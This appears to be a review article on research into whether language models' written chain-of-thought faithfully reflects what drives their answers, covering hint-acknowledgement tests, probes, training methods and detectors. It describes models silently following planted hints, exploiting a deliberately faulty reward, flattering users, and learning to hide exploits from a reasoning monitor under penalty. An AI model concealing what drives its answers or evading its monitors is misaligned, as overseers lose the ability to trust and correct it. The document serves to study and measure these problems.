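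Steps that look alike can have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. This had no effect the first time, but the second time it found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Fewer than one step in 50 was consequential in the main data, which came from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. Other language models were bad at finding these steps by reading. Random guessing scores about 0.02 on the measure used, and noise limits a perfect judge to around 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that limit. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with right answers. Wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer.

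Du and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, 100 stories in which online readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, sometimes adding a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The hint raised agreement with the author's side from 37% to 95%. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, so in most cases no single step changed the likely answer, including any that mentioned the hint.

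The measure can't show that the cue made the reasoning unnecessary. Suppose a model always works out 17 × 6 in writing, always gets 102, and could not answer without the written work. Its chance of success is 100% from the start, so every step has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage.

The same problem affects one of their conclusions about reasoning models. When reasoning was turned on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They say the model has effectively solved these problems before it starts its response. But they estimate that likelihood by letting the model finish its reasoning, so the result may only show that the model reliably solves these problems by writing that reasoning out.

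### Models that settle early

Stopping the model partway through its reasoning and making it answer avoids this problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this at successive points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

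On a corrected version of MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

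| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one MMLU response, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times. The probe was more than 90% confident in the final answer throughout. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for an older version of the language, then switched when the difference between versions came up in the text.

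Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing without saying so. Their experiment doesn't establish that the reasoning is a show for the reader, as the word suggests. A model may lean strongly towards an answer and still check the alternatives. The check changed nothing on most of these questions, but the model couldn't have determined that without doing it.

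Reconsideration or backtracking appeared in 2.0% of steps in R1's confident responses, compared with 4.5% in the rest. This difference of about two to one is much weaker than the abstract's claim that these moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the harder GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. A substantial part of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary for the answer on both sets.

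### Removing shared concepts

A model may use the same internal concepts whether or not it writes out its reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the model's internal activity as it answered directly and again after a chain of thought, then used a sparse autoencoder to split both recordings into features. Next, they removed the features that were active both times from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

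Δp = P(answer | original activity) − P(answer | activity without the shared features)

Removing the shared features usually caused a large drop, while removing the same number of other features chosen at random had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some influential features also corresponded to ideas that the written reasoning never mentioned.

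Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, but the evidence is indirect because their main test removes features from a run in which the model wrote no reasoning. They also included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. A large Δp shows that some of the same concepts influence the answer in both cases, but the written steps may still be unnecessary.

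### Which test answers which question?

These experiments all claim to measure faithfulness, or something close to it, but they answer different questions.

| Test | Question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a mention of the hint | Would a reader learn about the hint? | Whether the text produced the answer |
| Replace, cut or corrupt the text | Does the answer depend on the text? | Whether the text is an accurate account |
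| Unlearn a step | Does the knowledge in the step support the answer? | Whether the model used the step it wrote |
| Causal mediation | How much of the hint's effect can pass through the text? | Whether the text only justifies a choice already made |
| Restart from each step | Where did the likely outcome change? | Whether predictable steps were necessary |
| Probe the model or force an answer | When did the model settle on an answer? | Whether later checking could have changed it |
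| Remove shared concepts | Do direct and reasoned answers rely on the same concepts? | Whether the text mentions those concepts |

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that compares visible with hidden influence in a model's written reasoning. They map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then estimate how much the model relies on those steps (D₂) and on other earlier text (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). On maths and multi-step questions, a higher share at the final answer went with greater uncertainty but had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct. The measure wouldn't detect silent use of a hint in the prompt, because it takes the whole prompt as given and measures only influence among the written steps.

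The studies disagree most clearly about model size. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less faithful, while Wang and colleagues conclude that they are more faithful. Both results could be true of the same model. A larger model may need its written reasoning less, which lowers its score when researchers remove the text. It may also use much the same concepts with or without that text, which raises its score on Wang and colleagues' test. Boppana and colleagues' results fit the idea that larger models need the text less, since the largest DeepSeek model settled on its MMLU answers earlier than the small ones did.

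The tests also give conflicting results on individual responses. In the same silent cases on OpenbookQA, Gemma-3-4B's reasoning after a professor's hint passed the filler test 15% of the time but had a significant indirect effect on average. A user deciding whether to trust the explanation would need to know about the professor's hint, which neither result reveals. METR's result matters more to a developer deciding whether to monitor the reasoning for complex plans. Most of these tests require access to the raw reasoning or the model's internals, so outside researchers can't run them on the leading closed models. The models tested here are all from 2025 or earlier.

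## Can training make models report the cues they use?

Training can make models report answer hints much more often, including some kinds of hint that were not in the training data. There is much less evidence that it makes their reasoning more faithful in other ways.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to encourage models to report the cues they use, because it rewards only the final answer. In Anthropic's experiment with this kind of training, the rate at which models acknowledged cues rose at first but levelled off below 30%.

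Rewarding the admission itself creates a different problem. Suppose a professor's hint changes a model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions. If the model learns to write "I chose this because of the professor" every time, its acknowledgement rate is 100%, but the statement is false for the other 800. Researchers therefore also measure *specificity*, the share of uninfluenced answers for which the model doesn't blame the hint. There are two common ways to combine the measures:

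balanced accuracy = (acknowledgement rate + specificity) / 2

G-mean = √(acknowledgement rate × specificity)

A model that always blames the professor and a model that never does both score 50% on the first and 0% on the second.

### Fine-tuning on edited reasoning

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a method they call verbalization fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B to say when a hint had influenced its answer. They gave the model MMLU questions with and without hints that pointed to wrong answers. When the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they had Claude Sonnet 4 edit its reasoning from the unhinted question to give the hinted answer and name the hint as the reason. When the hint had made no difference, the training example contained ordinary reasoning that didn't mention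 it.

This stage used only two hints, the black squares and a wrong answer inserted as the model's own. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the prompts, the reward went to the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Developers can introduce such faults by accident, and the experiment tested whether a model that learned to exploit one would report doing so.

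The table covers the five hints that appeared only in the reinforcement learning stage. By the end of that stage, every version of the model followed the hints more than 99% of the time.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Acknowledgement rate before | Acknowledgement rate after | Responses that silently followed the hint, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
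| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

At first, training the model to ignore hints cut silent hint-following from 9% of responses to 2.5%, while verbalization fine-tuning cut it only to 6%. But training with the faulty reward made the model follow hints again, and by then it had almost stopped mentioning them.

The 94% figure was measured after the model had practised exploiting all five hints, so it doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar ones. When Turpin and colleagues left three hints out of both stages, the acknowledgement rate on those three was 74%. The model followed them without saying so in 15% of responses, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning.

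It is also unclear how much of the 94% is accurate self-reporting. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model rarely attributed its answer to a hint that had made no difference. Its specificity on the five hints was 97%, and its balanced accuracy was 68%. Balanced accuracy peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began attributing almost every answer to the hint. Because hints were by then determining nearly every answer, a stock phrase crediting the hint would also have been accurate nearly every time.

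The admissions also became less informative. In early ones, the model often gave both the hinted answer and the answer its analysis supported, while in later ones it mostly just noted that there was a hint.

Turpin and colleagues measured whether models disclosed the hints, but not whether the answers depended more on the written reasoning. The hints were simple enough to follow without reasoning. The researchers warn that on harder tasks, training a model to write about exploits might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

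### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

False admissions are costly under a method from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how it would answer a changed version of the question. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right:

F = 1 if g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c, otherwise 0

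Here g is the simulator, x_o is the question with the hint, and r_o and y_o are the model's reasoning and answer. The changed question x_c leaves out the hint, and y_c is the model's actual answer to x_c. If the model's reasoning falsely attributes its answer to the professor's hint, the simulator will probably predict a change of answer that doesn't happen.

If the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, making up to ten attempts to pass. Training then makes the passing versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

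The method isn't meant to stop models from following hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut their husband was saving, and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the act minor and answered no, without citing the user's opinion. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still answered no.

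Hase and Potts trained on six hints and tested on those and six others. With the hints used in training, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. In the set that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the hint's effects before training. Afterwards it detected 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

Much of this improvement carried over to new hints, but not to hints *against* an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. The table shows results on MMLU.

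| Model and hints | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new hints | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B, new hints | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B, hints for an option | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, hints against an option | 53% | 57% |

The last row is surprising because every question had only two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have reported both kinds of evidence. Hase and Potts suspect the problem is negation, which language models have handled badly in earlier studies.

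Anthropic's correction for accidental switches also can't be used with only two options, because it requires options that no hint suggested. Hase and Potts mostly had the model choose its most likely token, which removes most of the randomness, but an irrelevant change to a prompt can still flip an answer.

The researchers also used the method on broader questions. A language model wrote variations on each original question, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator had to predict the trained model's answers. Gains were only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the simulator improved even without seeing the reasoning, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from more useful explanations. Training on hints didn't help with these variations, and training on the variations didn't help with hints. Learning to name a planted hint therefore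 doesn't seem to teach a model to explain itself in general.

Describing the simulation test in the prompt helped Qwen3-235B, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort barely changed its G-mean, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model disclose more.

Hase and Potts also found that their method raised G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning. However, Turpin and colleagues designed verbalization fine-tuning to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and most of their improvement came during that later stage.

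### Do better scores on one test carry over to others?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on tests of faithfulness. Using their framework, FaithMATE, they sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them on one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or, with preference optimisation (DPO), to prefer it over the lowest-scoring one, and checked the trained model on the other tests.

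The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with science and logic questions. Four of the six tests alter the model's written reasoning by cutting it off, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. A fifth makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. The sixth, used only for checking, compares which words in the prompt matter for the reasoning and which matter for the answer.

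| Test used in training | Tests used for checking | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The other five | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| One that alters the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| One that alters the text | The other three that alter it | 96 of 144 (67%) |

Random changes would raise about half of the scores, so raising 67% is a weak result. Some of the tests also appear to conflict. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model does well on the inserted-mistakes test if its answer changes with the text, but does well on the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same.

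The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with imitation on scales with a maximum of 1. Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the training target because its gains carried over most consistently. The training didn't reduce average accuracy, which rose by 6 to 8 points on the science questions and barely changed on the logic ones.

Adding together the weight changes from two trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on cut-off text and the other on filler, had a much larger effect. On the science questions, this raised the score for cut-off text from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38, but made the paraphrasing score worse.

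FaithMATE doesn't measure whether models acknowledge hints, so it can't show whether training on these tests makes them do so. Sun and colleagues left this measure out because, as Young found, the result depends on how researchers identify acknowledgement.

### Training for consistency

The simulation test is an example of a more general idea. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on the relations between their answers as well as on each answer separately. One version of their proposal is to maximise

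L(θ) + λ × average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

where L(θ) is the ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ, and φ scores how well answers y₁ and y₂ to related prompts x₁ and x₂ fit together. The number λ sets how much consistency counts.

To discourage flattery, φ could be 0 if the model gives the same answer whatever opinion the user states, and −1 if it doesn't. To encourage accurate self-reports, φ could measure how well a model's description of its behaviour matches what it does. If a model says that the professor's opinion determined its answer, removing the opinion should change the answer.

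These two aims can conflict. The comparison model that Turpin and colleagues trained to ignore hints learned the first kind of consistency, but it became the least likely to report using hints once the reward favoured using them. Changing either the description or the behaviour can also fix a mismatch between them. Pres and colleagues see uses for both, but only changing the description makes a model more transparent about what it already does.

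Consistency doesn't guarantee good answers either. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent, which is why the formula keeps the ordinary objective. Pres and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which consistency training made flattery worse. They argue for a research programme and don't test whether such training would make models report hints more often.

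### Penalising what a model admits

Punishing a model for bad behaviour it admits to can teach it to stop admitting to that behaviour. Turpin and colleagues cite an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues in which models under enough pressure from a monitor learned to hide their exploits.

Developers who count only the shortcuts a model mentions could overestimate how well such a penalty works and miss a rise in hidden shortcuts. In an invented example, a model takes 1,000 shortcuts and mentions 900 of them in its reasoning. After developers penalise the mentions, it takes 560 and mentions 360. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by 60%, but total shortcuts have fallen by only 44%, and hidden ones have doubled from 100 to 200.

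Turpin and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train a model directly against the monitor that reads its reasoning. Google similarly states in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids "training directly against our monitors". It does use the monitors' findings to fix flaws in its training environments, which removes opportunities for shortcuts without penalizing the model for mentioning them. thezvi suggests that indirect pressure may be making models harder to monitor even when developers avoid direct penalties.

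### Reading internal activity instead

A detector that doesn't rely on what the model writes might avoid this problem. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one called VERITAS. It estimates how activity at each layer of a model tends to affect the final layer, then translates that activity into the words it makes more likely. For each layer and each fifth of the chain of thought, it looks for words that distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning about the same question. A simple classifier uses the strength of these words, and how that strength changes, to label new chains as faithful or unfaithful, but it doesn't identify the hint.

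The researchers tested it on two collections of labelled reasoning. BonaFide contains 1,016 chains of thought from ten models, and in every chain the model followed a misleading hint. A chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and 87.5% don't. In FaithCoT-Bench, experts labelled chains on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

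| Questions | VERITAS, using Qwen3-4B | VERITAS, using Llama-3.1-8B | Small language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 85% | 88% | 43% to 58% |
| Algebra | 77% | 72% | 54% to 67% |
| Logic | 72% | 69% | 59% to 61% |
| Misconceptions | 77% | 77% | 48% to 57% |
| Biomedicine | 64% | 62% | 44% to 48% |

These results don't show that VERITAS can detect a hint that the text conceals. The researchers recorded the activity of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B while those models processed finished chains, most or all of which other models had written. The detector therefore measures how one model responds to another's reasoning, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes use the activity of the model that was answering the question.

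BonaFide is an especially weak test of hidden influence, because its labels depend on whether the text acknowledges the hint, and a careful reader could see that in the text. The judges in the comparison were models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their poor scores are little evidence of how well a stronger judge would do.

VERITAS also loses accuracy on unfamiliar material. With Qwen3-4B, a classifier trained on one part of FaithCoT-Bench kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy on the other parts, while guessing would keep about 69%. Average balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 64%, a loss of roughly a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

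Even on familiar material, the detector would raise many false alarms if unfaithful reasoning were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains are unfaithful and the detector is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful chains, which is close to its average across the five sets. It would flag about 38 of the unfaithful chains and 238 of the faithful ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.
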